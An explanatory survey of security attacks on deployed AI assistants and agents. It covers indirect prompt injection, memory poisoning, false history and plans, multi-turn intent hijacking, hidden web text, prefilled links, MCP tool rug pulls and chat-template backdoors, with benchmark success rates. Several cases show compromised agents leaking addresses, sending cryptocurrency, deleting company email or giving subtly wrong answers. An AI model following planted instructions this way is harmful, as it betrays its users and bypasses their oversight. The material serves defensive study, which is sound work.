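# Attacks on AI systems after deployment: context, interface and persistent memory

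## What can be attacked once an AI system is in use

A large language model is a program that continues text. In training, its developer adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the program is good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. The developer then deploys the model, or puts it into use, usually with the weights frozen. The deployed assistant's behaviour depends on its weights, the text it receives, the software it can operate and any notes it keeps between sessions. Someone who alters the text, software or notes can change the assistant's behaviour without changing the weights.

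An attacker might hide instructions in a web page that the assistant will read, exploit the way the assistant and its user communicate, or get false information into the assistant's stored notes. Some of these attacks end within a minute, while others go unnoticed for weeks before they take effect and then continue until someone removes them. Security research was slow to study the long-lived attacks. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a field that traditionally studied the contents of a model's weights and the manipulation of prompts within a single conversation, neither of which covers stored notes.

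### The parts of a deployed system

The context window is all the text a model can draw on when it produces a response. It includes the conversation so far, standing instructions, documents, the results of software tools and any memories the system has recalled. A session is one conversation or task and starts with a fresh context window. An agent is a model that takes actions through software tools, such as sending an email or running code, as well as answering.

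*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) models an agent's work as a loop in which the agent parses the request, retrieves information, reasons, plans, picks an action, carries it out, reads the result and reviews its own output before starting again. Memory and the tool interface are outside the loop and persist from one pass to the next. The table breaks the whole system down a little further.

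| Part | What it is | Who can change it | How long a change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training | The developer, or anyone who tampers with the training data or the model file | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model |
| System prompt | Standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation | The developer and the operator (the organisation running the service) | Until one of them edits it |
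| Context window | All the text behind one response | Everyone whose text gets in, including authors of web pages and emails | Until the session ends, unless the system copies something into storage |
| Tools | Software the model can call, with descriptions of what it does | The operator who connects a tool and the supplier who maintains it | Until the operator removes or repairs the tool |
| Document stores | Collections the system searches for relevant passages | Anyone who can add a document, or publish a page that the store collects | Until someone removes the document and updates the index |
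| Long-term memory | Information kept outside the weights for later sessions | The system itself, prompted by the user or by material it reads | Until deletion or expiry, and sometimes longer |
| Startup files | Text loaded at the start of every session, such as project notes | The user, the operator and any agent with permission to edit files | Every session until someone edits the file |

Changes to a model's weights last a long time, but few people can make them. Almost anyone can get text into the context window, which is cleared when the session ends. A stranger's text can also reach long-term memory and startup files indirectly, through the agent, and what it leaves there remains after the session.

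In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) ranks the sources of instructions from most to least deserving of trust: developer, operator, user and environment. The environment includes web pages, tool results and everything else the agent comes across. But Chu says most agents implicitly treat text from the environment as highly trustworthy.

Stored text has no effect on a model until it is loaded back into a context window. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, distinguish unconditional loading, where the system adds stored text to the context by default, from conditional loading, where the text returns only through a search, a file access or a tool call. A startup file is the clearest example of unconditional loading. Many memory systems load entries conditionally, through search, so an entry may have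 no effect for months.

Lin and colleagues point out that a bigger context window is not a form of long-term memory, because nothing in it carries over between sessions automatically. One way to carry content over is compaction, which summarises a long session so that the summary can replace or outlast the full text. If the summary is saved to long-term memory, a sentence from a web page can survive the session in which the agent read it.

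### Instructions and data in one stream

Well-written conventional software keeps commands separate from data. A database query, for example, can have a slot for a customer's name, and the database treats whatever the customer types there as a name, even if it is a command. A language model has no such slot, because the system joins the operator's instructions, the user's question and the text of a web page into one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and the model computes what comes next from the whole sequence. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting weakness "instruction-data boundary blindness", meaning that outside text that looks like an instruction can work as one.

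Developers use special tokens to mark which text came from the operator, the user or a tool, and they further train the model to prioritise instructions in that order. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) review this training in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* and conclude that such defences inside the model improve safety in general but are not a universal defence. The tokens are part of the same stream as the rest of the text, and the model follows them only through a learned tendency that no separate software enforces. Training a model to ignore every instruction it finds in a document would not help, because people often want those instructions followed, as when a user asks an agent to install a program using the steps on its download page.

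A prompt injection is an attack in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if someone types the text into the conversation, and indirect if the text is in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email.

Dash and colleagues describe a second weakness, which an attacker can exploit without giving the model any instruction. When a context window holds text from many sources, a model cannot reliably tell which source a statement came from. It may then mistake a sentence on a web page about what the user likes for something the user said. This may be the more troublesome weakness for a system that keeps notes about its user, because a filter that looks for commands will not catch a false statement of fact.

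### One assistant, two sessions

Suppose a man asks his assistant to summarise an article about soft drinks. The page also contains text written to make the assistant record that he prefers a particular brand. He gets a good summary and closes the window. Three weeks later he asks the assistant for a shopping list for a party, and the list includes that brand. The article does not appear in this second conversation, and he has probably forgotten it.

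The false preference is an example from Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, who describe both sessions with two equations. The first covers writing:

M' = M ∪ W(U, M)

M is the memory bank, the set of entries the assistant holds before the session. U = (q, d) is the user's input, where q is the query (here, the request for a summary) and d is any attached material (here, the article). W is the memory writer, which takes the input and the existing memory and produces a set of new entries, which is often empty. The sign ∪ means "together with", and M' is the memory bank afterwards.

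The second equation covers use:

y = G(U', R(U', M'))

U' is the user's input in the later session, here the request for a shopping list. R is the retrieval mechanism, which selects from M' the entries that seem relevant to U'. G is the language model, which generates the response y from U' and the selected entries.

The attacker in this model controls only part of d. He cannot see or edit M, does not know how W and R work, has no access to the weights or the system prompt, and is absent from the second session. Since d does not appear in the second equation, the article can affect the second session only through M'.

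W can take two forms. In some assistants, the model saves an entry by calling a memory tool. In others, a separate program processes the conversation and selects what to keep, so an entry can appear without the model having called a tool to save it. The union sign is also a simplification, because it only adds entries. Real systems merge, compress and discard entries between sessions, as Lin and colleagues describe, and the false preference has to survive those changes too.

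### Writing, recall and use

For the attack to work, the attacker's false entry m must get through the stages of writing, recall and use. W must include m among the entries it produces in the first session, R must select m in the later session, and m must cause G to produce a response y that serves the attacker's aim.

Success at each stage of an attack needs a careful definition. *MemSecBench* (2026), a test suite for memory attacks, compares the memory store before and after a session and counts a write only if the stored content has changed; a successful call to the memory tool is not enough. Pulipaka and colleagues also require the new entry to match the attacker's intended meaning.

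Now let N be the number of attempts, N_W the number in which the system stores the attacker's content, N_R the number of those in which the content comes back in a later session, and N_U the number of those in which it changes what the system says or does. Then:

- write rate = N_W / N
- recall rate = N_R / N_W
- use rate = N_U / N_R

Multiplying the three rates cancels the intermediate counts and leaves N_U / N, the end-to-end rate. Xie and colleagues define their measurements this way. For one model acting as a shopping assistant, they report an end-to-end rate of 66.2%, which matches the product 97.5% × 98.7% × 68.8%.

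The rates can be multiplied even if the stages are not independent, because each rate after the first counts only the cases that got through the stage before. A use rate alone is therefore a poor measure of danger, since a model that acts on nearly every false memory it recalls is still hard to attack if it hardly ever stores one. Multiplying average rates gives only an approximate end-to-end rate. Xie and colleagues' average rates across all models and settings multiply to about 43%, while the average end-to-end rate is 41.9%, because the models that wrote to memory most readily were not always the ones that acted most readily on what they had written.

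Some experiments measure the stages separately. In one set of 200 tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the false memory only 15 times, too few to show much about recall and use. They therefore tested those stages on a fixed sample of memories for every model, and reported combined rates separately.

A single write can affect many later sessions, but an experiment of this kind usually checks only one, so its end-to-end rate can understate the effect of a lasting entry. Suppose a stored entry has a 50% chance of being recalled in any session and a 40% chance of being used once recalled. The chance of an effect is then 20% in one session, but about 89% in at least one of ten sessions if they are independent. In practice they won't be quite independent, because an entry that doesn't match what the user asks about in one session is likely not to match in the next, so the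 real figure over ten sessions could be a good deal lower.

### Delay, dwell time and time horizon

Three spans of time describe an attack, all measured from the moment the attacker's content enters the system. The delay ends at the content's first effect, the time horizon at its last effect, and the dwell time at its discovery or removal. The table shows three attacks on one timeline with invented dates, where day 0 is the day of deployment.

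| | Poisoned training data | Single-session attack | Memory attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Day −200 | Day 30, 10:00 | Day 30 |
| First effect | Day 40 | Day 30, 10:01 | Day 51 |
| Last effect | Day 290 | Day 30, 10:20 | Day 80 |
| Discovery | Day 300 | Day 33 | Day 90 |
| Delay | 240 days | 1 minute | 21 days |
| Time horizon | 490 days | 20 minutes | 50 days |
| Dwell time | 500 days | 3 days | 60 days |

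Training data is poisoned before deployment, when someone adds harmful examples to the data from which the model learns its weights. The effect may not appear until a particular word, topic or situation triggers it, which may never happen. The single-session attack finishes long before anyone finds it, so finding it sooner, three days later, would have changed only the clean-up. Finding the memory attack on day 40 would have prevented all of its effects.

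Deleting an entry from an AI system's memory does not always end its effects. Lin and colleagues note that one entry can leave derivatives in summaries, search indexes and shared stores, and these may return after someone has deleted the original.

*Bad Memory* (2026) compares indirect prompt injection to cross-site scripting, a close parallel from web security in which an attacker's code runs in the browser of someone visiting a legitimate site. It likens an ordinary injection to the reflected form, where the code arrives with a request and works only then. It likens an injection through memory to the stored form, where the site saves the code and serves it to later visitors.

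Chu classifies attacks by delay alone: within one call to the model, within one session, across sessions, or not bounded by sessions. The last class includes dormant attacks in the weights and gradual drift, where an agent's behaviour shifts through long exposure to a biased environment. Drift has no identifiable moment of entry from which to measure a delay. Among 116 papers published up to April 2026, Chu found no benchmark for the two slower classes. Xie and colleagues, Dash and colleagues and *MemSecBench* have begun to close that gap with tests that follow stored content into a later session. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) still finds the experimental work concentrated on attacks with fairly immediate effects.

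### "Inference time" and "deployment time"

Published taxonomies also sort attacks by when they happen, but they divide the phases differently. Inference means running a trained model to get an output. Villa and colleagues recognise only two phases, learning and inference, and put everything after deployment in the second. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) also merges inference with deployment, defining inference-time attacks as those made through the model's input interface during deployment. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, keep deployment time as a third class, for attacks on updates, configurations and the points where a model connects to other systems. But they list jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules) under both inference and deployment, so even their taxonomy does not fully separate the two.

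None of these labels shows how long an attack lasts. Villa and colleagues do classify persistence separately, and they label prompt injection transient, meaning limited to a single interaction or session. That holds for an assistant without memory. Xie and colleagues treat route and duration as independent, so either a direct or an indirect injection may end with the session or outlast it.

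## Manipulating what the model reads during a session

Anyone who can add text to a model's context window may be able to steer the model, even if the system has no long-term memory. An attacker can plant instructions in a document, falsify an agent's record of its own work, or lead the agent towards a harmful act in small steps. The attacker's text normally disappears when the session ends, but the agent's actions are harder to undo.

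### Instructions in material the model reads

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks by someone other than the person typing. Early research on prompt injection had assumed that the person typing was the attacker.

The attacker plants instructions where an assistant is likely to read them, such as in a web page, a code repository or an email. Later the victim makes an ordinary request, perhaps for a summary of the page. The assistant's software fetches the page and adds its text to the context window alongside the request. If the model follows the planted instructions, it may slant its answer or call a tool. The tool's result then enters the context window, sometimes with further instructions. Greshake and colleagues built a test assistant on GPT-4 that, once compromised, fetched new instructions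 from a simulated attacker's server before answering each request.

The researchers also tested Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search assistant. They planted instructions in a page on their own computer, where nobody else could stumble on them, and opened it in a browser with Bing Chat in the sidebar. In most of their tests, the model kept following the instructions for the rest of the conversation. In one, a researcher played a journalist asking about the weather. Bing Chat answered, asked about his work, learned his name and used it to press him to open a link. The instructions set the goal but didn't specify how to persuade him. Bing Chat would end a session if a user typed a known jailbreak, but it followed similar text from a page.

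The attack worked less well on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Planted comments could affect its suggestions in small examples but had much less effect in larger programs. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated that the attacks were possible but did not measure how often they succeed.

### One attempt or many

Some developers now publish success rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. A rate may describe a single attempt, or the chance that at least one of k attempts works. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success would be:

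1 − (1 − p)^k

The table compares this formula with test results for four versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The figures for Opus 5 and 4.8 come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The tests used different settings, so the rows do not show a trend.

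| Model | One attempt | Many attempts | Many attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% (15 attempts) | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% (15 attempts) | 7.2% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% (200 attempts) | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% (100 attempts) | 99.2% |

The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts, probably because attacks succeed early in some scenarios and fail in others no matter how often the attacker tries. The first column therefore can't substitute for the second, so testers have to measure both.

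Which figure matters more depends on how easily an attacker can try again. The one-attempt rate roughly describes the risk from an attacker who gets a single chance to put text in front of a particular assistant, while the rate over repeated attempts applies to one who can send a new email every day. An attacker can also make up for a low rate by reaching many assistants. If 100,000 assistants read the same page and the attack works on 0.2% of them, it works 200 times.

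Results also vary with the agent's task. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but attacks on the agent that operated a computer through its screen succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards on. Anthropic has since reported a 0% attack success rate for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result is strong, but the sample is small. If each scenario were one independent trial, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. According to the same article, OpenAI admitted in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

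Other developers' models did worse than Opus 5 in the same test. According to results quoted by Schneier on Security, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published the comparison, in which its own model did best, but an outside security firm, Gray Swan, built the test. The figures date from July 2026, before OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

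Developers' own reports are harder to compare because they don't present the same kinds of results. VentureBeat found that Anthropic gave results for several numbers of attempts with Opus 4.8, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks and Google published no injection test for Gemini 3. A model can do well against known attacks and still fail against an attacker who adapts. Results also vary with the route of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate when the attack came through the chat itself and a higher one when it came through tools and outside content.

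### False history and false plans

As an agent works, its software keeps a record of what the user asked, what the agent has done and what it should do next. The model retains nothing between calls, so the software sends it this record again at every step, and the model continues from whatever the record contains.

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, write the context at time t as:

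c_t = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t)

Here p_t is the user's prompt, d_t is outside data such as a web page, k is fixed knowledge and h_t is the history of earlier interactions. An indirect prompt injection adds text to d_t, while a false-history attack adds text to h_t and breaks the assumption that the agent's own record is true.

The researchers tried this on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. At first, a plain request in a reply on X was enough to make the agent send a stranger 0.001 ether, a small sum of real money. They then marked outside text as data and told the model not to obey it, which stopped that attack.

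The same defence also failed to stop false history. On the chat service Discord, the researchers sent the agent a message that was formatted to look like part of its past conversation and ended with a harmless question. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. When another user later asked for a transfer on X, the agent sent the funds to the attacker's address, this time on a test network. The attack reached a second person because ElizaOS kept one history for all users and platforms. In an agent that discards its history, the false entry would have lasted only until the end of the session.

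Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a set of simulated cryptocurrency tasks, to measure the effect. They gave four models the same malicious content, either in a tool's output or as a retrieved memory. In 390 trading tests with an ordinary system prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried out the attacker's task 0.8% of the time when the content came from a tool and 73.9% when it came as a memory. For GPT-4o, the rates were 75.1% and 96.2%.

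Warnings in the system prompt helped only somewhat, lowering the success rate of false-memory attacks on Claude to 56.9%. Telling the agent to get the user's confirmation before any transaction lowered it further, to 35.9%. But with the same instruction, GPT-4o completed only 11 of 78 ordinary trading tasks, compared with 68 without it, probably because it kept stopping to ask. Training a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on examples of the attack worked better, reducing the attack's success rate on simple one-step tasks from 85.1% to 1.7%.

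Part of the gap between tools and memories may come from how CrAIBench presents memories. The test supplies them alongside the user's request, and in a sample run the false memory appears in a message labelled as the user's. Developers train models to give users' messages more weight than tool results. An agent that loads its memories this way would have the same weakness, but one that loads them differently might not.

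An attacker can corrupt an agent's plan even if the agent keeps no history between sessions. In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) tested this on Agent-E, which carries out tasks in a web browser and starts each session afresh. One model, the planner, breaks the user's request into steps and checks progress after another model carries out each one. The attack adds false steps to the plan once, at the start. The attacker has to make these steps fit the user's request, because the planner tends to reject steps that don't.

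The researchers wrote 15 tests for each of four aims and ran each test five times. False steps unrelated to the user's request never got the agent to leak private data. Steps on the same topic as the request succeeded 35.6% of the time, and a chain of plausible steps leading from the request to the leak succeeded 53.3% of the time. In a recipe search, such a chain might go from finding nearby restaurants to looking up the user's address, then to sending the address to an outside site. Agent-E was easiest to sway on matters of opinion, where on-topic steps worked 94.7% of the time. They worked 18.7% of the time on matters of fact, presumably because the agent came across the right answer as it browsed.

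A second test compared this chained attack with ordinary injections from web pages, on 45 browsing tasks with GPT-4o as the main model. Without defences, both attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time. Marking web text as data and adding safety instructions stopped most of the page injections, but the chained attack still leaked the user's details 46% of the time with Agent-E. With Browser-use, which has no separate planner, the researchers altered the agent's history instead, and the attack leaked the details 63% of the time.

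All these rates assume the attacker has already changed the record, so they are closer to use rates than to end-to-end rates. The researchers made the change themselves, and they call this a weak form of attack because it leaves the user's request, the web pages and the system prompt unchanged. But writing to an agent's stored state is usually harder than publishing a web page. Patlan and colleagues suggest that attackers could get access through insecure storage on the user's device, third-party cloud services or compromised browser extensions. They also cite a DeepSeek database, full of chat histories, that the security firm Wiz found open to the public in January 2025. The models tested are also old by now, so the comparisons between attacks are more useful than the percentages.

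### Gradual steering over many turns

A planted instruction or a false plan can work in a single step, but attackers can also spread the work over several turns, or exchanges with the agent or its surroundings. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a test suite of 644 such attacks in 28 simulated environments, including workplaces and an online shop. One model plans the attack, another writes the messages or planted text and revises them based on the agent's responses, and a third judges whether the attack has reached its goal. The maximum number of turns ranges from 5 to 20, depending on the type of attack.

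In two of the five types, the attacker is the agent's own user. In the other three, the attacker controls some of the material the agent reads. The table gives success rates for three of the six models tested.

| Attack | How it works | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent hijacking | A user talks the agent into a harmful task over several messages | 59.8% | 46.2% | 27.2% |
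| Tool chaining | A user splits a harmful task into tool calls that look harmless one by one | 94.6% | 95.9% | 73.3% |
| Objective drifting | Planted text gradually shifts the agent's priorities | 73.7% | 15.8% | 5.3% |
| Task injection | Planted text links a harmful task to the user's task through plausible steps | 21.5% | 43.1% | 0.0% |
| Memory poisoning | Planted text becomes a stored preference that later excuses a harmful act | 51.3% | 67.3% | 38.8% |

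In one example of intent hijacking, an attacker poses as an internal auditor. He asks for an overview of the company's email from vendors, then for a memo about fraudulent messages, then for a standard rule to filter them. By the fifth message, the agent is deleting email across the whole organisation, including old messages. Jiang and colleagues say it would have refused to do this if asked directly.

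Objective drifting can be less dramatic. In one case, a shopping agent told to keep costs down chose a $13.71 T-shirt when the product pages were unaltered, but a $49.99 one after reading pages with planted praise for premium goods.

Task injection never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5, but nearly three-quarters of the tool chains did. Resistance to planted instructions evidently doesn't help much when the user is the attacker and each call looks legitimate. Jiang and colleagues report an overall rate of 69.9% for GPT-5.1, but the five rates average 60.2%, and the reported figure matches the average without task injection.

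Attacks succeeded more often as the researchers allowed more turns. Task injection against GPT-4o rose from zero to about 80% with a limit of five turns. Against Qwen-3, an open-weight model, it levelled off at about 90% by the third turn. Some of this rise comes from how successes are counted, since an attack that succeeds by the third turn also counts as a success when the limit is five. Extra turns give the attacker both more chances and more time to build a pretext, and these curves don't separate the two effects. Letting the attacker rewrite the text more times also helped, but less than allowing more turns.

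Jiang and colleagues also compared task injection over several turns with a single planted message. The longer attack raised the success rate from 2.1% to 21.5% against GPT-5.1 and from 62.5% to 79.9% against GPT-4o. The rate barely changed against Gemini 3 Flash, from 41.0% to 43.1%, and stayed at zero against Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the single message was a well-known formula, while the longer attack was new and tailored to each task, so the increases can't be attributed to length alone.

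A filter that checks one piece of text at a time should miss an attack in which no single turn looks harmful. This was roughly true of intent hijacking, where Llama Guard, a classifier that screened the user's messages, lowered the success rate against GPT-5.1 only from 59.8% to 55.4%. But another classifier, which screened the text that tools returned, cut the success rate of objective drifting against the same model from 73.7% to 7.8%. The planted text must have looked more suspicious than the description of the attack suggests, and the techniques did include openly contradicting the instruction to save money. When the separate pieces are harmless, a defender has to monitor the interaction as a whole.

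### After the session ends

Closing a session removes planted instructions from the context window, along with any false history or plan that the system hasn't stored elsewhere. When Greshake and colleagues reset a compromised assistant, it behaved normally again until the user asked it to read its notes from the last conversation. The assistant had saved part of the planted text in those notes, and reading them compromised it again. A saved compaction summary can compromise a new session in the same way.

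A reset also leaves the original source in place. A web page or code package with planted text can start the attack again whenever an assistant reads it, so resetting one session doesn't protect other users.

A reset also does not undo what the agent did. The owner of an altered file may be able to restore it from a backup, but nobody can take back a home address that the agent has sent to a stranger. Blockchain transfers are irreversible, so the owner of the ether that ElizaOS sent could not cancel the payment.

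Messages can also carry the attack to other people. Greshake and colleagues built an email assistant that read a planted message, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the message to them. Any recipient whose assistant reads email automatically could then face the same attack in a new session. A changed startup file can likewise carry the attack into the agent's next session on the user's own machine. An attack that took a minute can therefore keep having effects for weeks. To find what it left behind, an investigator needs a log of the agent's messages, transfers and file changes that survives the session, because the conversation may be gone.

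## Attacks through the interface between person and model

A person using an AI assistant sees a web page, a link, a tool's name or a chat window, not the context window. Software converts what the person sees into the model's input, and people usually assume the two are the same. An attacker who changes that software, or finds a gap in it, can give the model text that the person has never read. The table lists five ways to do this.

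| Attack | Who changes what | What the person can see | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden page text | A site's owner or a contributor adds text that browsers don't display | The ordinary page, unless they inspect its code | Until someone edits the page |
| Prefilled link | A company or an attacker writes a request into a link | The request, in the link's address and in the assistant's input box | One session, or until deletion if the assistant saves it to memory |
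| Changed tool | The supplier rewrites a tool's description or code after approval | Usually the same name as before | Until the supplier reverses the change or the operator removes the tool |
| Altered chat template | Someone who redistributes a model edits the program that formats its messages | Their own message and the model's answer | Until the operator replaces the file |
| Look-alike window | A malicious browser extension draws a fake assistant | A window that looks genuine | Until someone removes the extension |

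### Page text that people cannot see

An assistant's software often extracts text from a web page's code, and it may keep words that a person can't see in a browser because they are tiny, match the background or lie beneath something else. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security firm Forcepoint, in which hidden text on a page about travel disruption presents a service as the official one for emergency bookings. The assistant saves this as a fact. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends the service.

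Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how common such text is. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl and added results from two services that scan the internet for connected machines. They found 15,387 prompt injections on 11,722 pages, a tiny share of the web. About 87% were invisible to people, mostly because they were in places that browsers never display, such as comments in the code or the headers that servers send before a page. Of the injections in displayable parts of pages, 2,939 were still there in January 2026, and 92% of those were concealed. In the main crawl, site operators had placed about four-fifths of the injections themselves.

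Some injections stay online for a long time. Among pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. But the sample included only pages where an injection had survived until October 2025, so the figure doesn't show how long injections typically last. About a third of the injections in displayable parts of pages were gone by January 2026, some because a job listing had closed or a form had changed.

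To test whether models would obey, the researchers then took 100 distinct injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, supplying each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% for plain text, 1.1% for HTML code and 0.2% for the server's full raw response. Plain text lacks the clues in HTML code that a sentence was hidden. The low rate for raw responses is partly misleading. Models failed to produce a usable answer in about a quarter of those runs, mainly because the input was too long.

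Small models given plain text followed the injections most often, 8% of the time. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway. Conversion to plain text normally discards headers and comments, so some of the 100 injections may never have reached the models in that format. If so, the rate for those that did would be higher than 3.9%. The test also involved only summaries, so it doesn't measure what an agent with access to email or payments would do.

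### Links with a request already filled in

Most major assistants accept links that open a new conversation with a request already in the input box. Some websites put such a link behind a "Summarize with AI" button. The request is for a summary, but it may also include an instruction to remember the site as a trusted source.

The website wrote the request, but the model receives it as a message from the user. A defence that marks web pages as untrusted data would therefore not cover it, and an assistant with long-term memory has some reason to save what looks like the user's own preference. The user is more likely to notice this attack than hidden page text, since hovering over the button shows the full address. But the request can run as soon as they click, so they may not read it until after the assistant has acted.

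Microsoft (2026) published an investigation of these links in February under the name "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Over 60 days, its researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts ("over 50" in the page's summary) meant to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All contained wording intended to have an effect beyond the session, and the most aggressive included whole passages of advertising copy for the assistant to store. Microsoft traced the trend to free code packages and website plugins that produce the buttons. The makers of these tools market them as a way to get cited in AI answers.

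The investigation counted attempts to poison memories, though Microsoft's reference to "real-world cases of AI memory poisoning" makes it easy to misread the result as a count of altered memories. Both the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) and Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* call them attempts. Microsoft gives no figure for how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or how many later recommendations changed. The one saved memory it shows comes from a demonstration with a fictional website.

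We can't calculate a write rate from these figures because we don't know how many people received each of the 50 prompts. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. The number of companies may also be too low, because a review of email traffic misses buttons on websites that no email linked to.

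### Tools that change after approval

Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard introduced in late 2024. Each tool has a description of what it does and when to call it, which the agent's software adds to the model's context window. *Beyond the Protocol* (2025) points out that the model gets the full description while the user sees only a simplified version. A tool's supplier can therefore put instructions to the model in the part the user doesn't see. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) also describes instructions written in invisible characters, which even someone who reads the full description can miss.

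A supplier can also offer a tool that behaves well until the user approves it, then change it. This is called a "rug pull", which *MCPXKIT* (2025) credits to the security firm Invariant Labs. *ETDI* (2025) describes a tool that supplies a new desktop wallpaper every day. After the user approves it, the supplier alters it to search the user's documents for financial terms and upload the files it finds, but keeps the old name and version number. The program that connects the model to the tool typically remembers the approval and doesn't check the full definition again, so the user isn't asked to approve the change. Attackers may also forge approval requests, so that a person agrees to something other than what the agent will do.

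The supplier has changed the wallpaper tool's code, so the attack doesn't depend on deceiving the model. A changed description instead steers the model, perhaps towards misusing another tool that the user trusts. *MCP-38* (2026) includes both changes in its definition of a rug pull. A client that compared descriptions would catch only a changed description, and code running on a supplier's own server is particularly hard for others to inspect.

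*MCPThreatHive* attributes the weakness to MCP's lack of version pinning, which would tie an approval to the exact description the user approved. According to *MCP-38*, current clients don't alert users when a definition changes. A supplier could restore the harmless version before anyone investigates, and investigators would then find no trace of the change unless someone had kept a copy of the altered version. The wallpaper tool is hypothetical, so it can't show how often suppliers do any of this.

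### Altered chat templates

A small program called a chat template joins the messages in a conversation into the single sequence that the model reads, and adds the markers that show who wrote each part. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, often come as a single file that contains the weights and the template. Volunteers and companies other than the original developer usually make and publish these files, compressing the weights so that the model can run on ordinary computers.

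Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, showed what one of these redistributors could do by editing the template. Let m be the conversation, T the original template and T′ the altered one. The attacker chooses a trigger phrase τ and a hidden instruction π:

T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

The attack inserts a hidden instruction ahead of the operator's system prompt, in the position that models learn to treat as most authoritative. It does this only when the user's message contains the trigger. Otherwise the model gets the same text as before, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the attack. Even when the trigger is present, the user sees only the message they typed. The attacker doesn't need to be present, because users will type a well-chosen trigger anyway.

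The researchers tested 18 models from seven families on factual questions, using an everyday request for precision as the trigger and an instruction to make plausible mistakes as the hidden text. They asked each model 500 questions with the original template and with the altered one, each with and without the trigger. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the original template and no trigger, and 14.8% with the altered template and the trigger. The other two conditions differed from the first by less than two percentage points on average. The mistakes were hard to spot. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model gave the correct answer, a priest, under normal conditions, but answered a doctor when the trigger was present in the altered template.

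Agents can do more damage. In one demonstration, the attack on a shopping agent was triggered when card fields appeared on a checkout page. In all four triggered runs, the agent sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. It sent nothing in three runs that never reached a checkout. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, the attack succeeded 68.9% of the time against GPT-OSS-20B, 60.9% against Mistral-8B and 19.2% against Qwen3-8B. When the attack failed against Qwen, it was usually because the model concentrated on the user's task or ran out of space while reasoning, not because it refused.

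Marking outside content as data made no measurable difference on AgentDojo, because the hidden instruction wasn't in the outside content. On a second benchmark, a stronger warning in the prompt cut the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks. A filter that checks the text after the template has run might do better, though the researchers didn't test one.

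The altered template survives restarts and is copied along with the model file. When the researchers uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, its automated scans raised no warning, because they check for malware and unsafe code, and a template that adds a sentence to a prompt is neither. An operator can extract the template and compare it with the developer's original, but organisations often customise templates for good reasons, so a difference doesn't prove tampering. People who use a model through its developer's own service are not exposed, because they don't download the file.

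### Changes to the answer after the model has written it

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, studied a different part of the software around a model, the wrapper code that processes an answer before the user sees it. In this attack the model answers normally, but the wrapper changes the answer before it reaches the user. The attack can therefore affect closed models offered over the internet as well as open ones.

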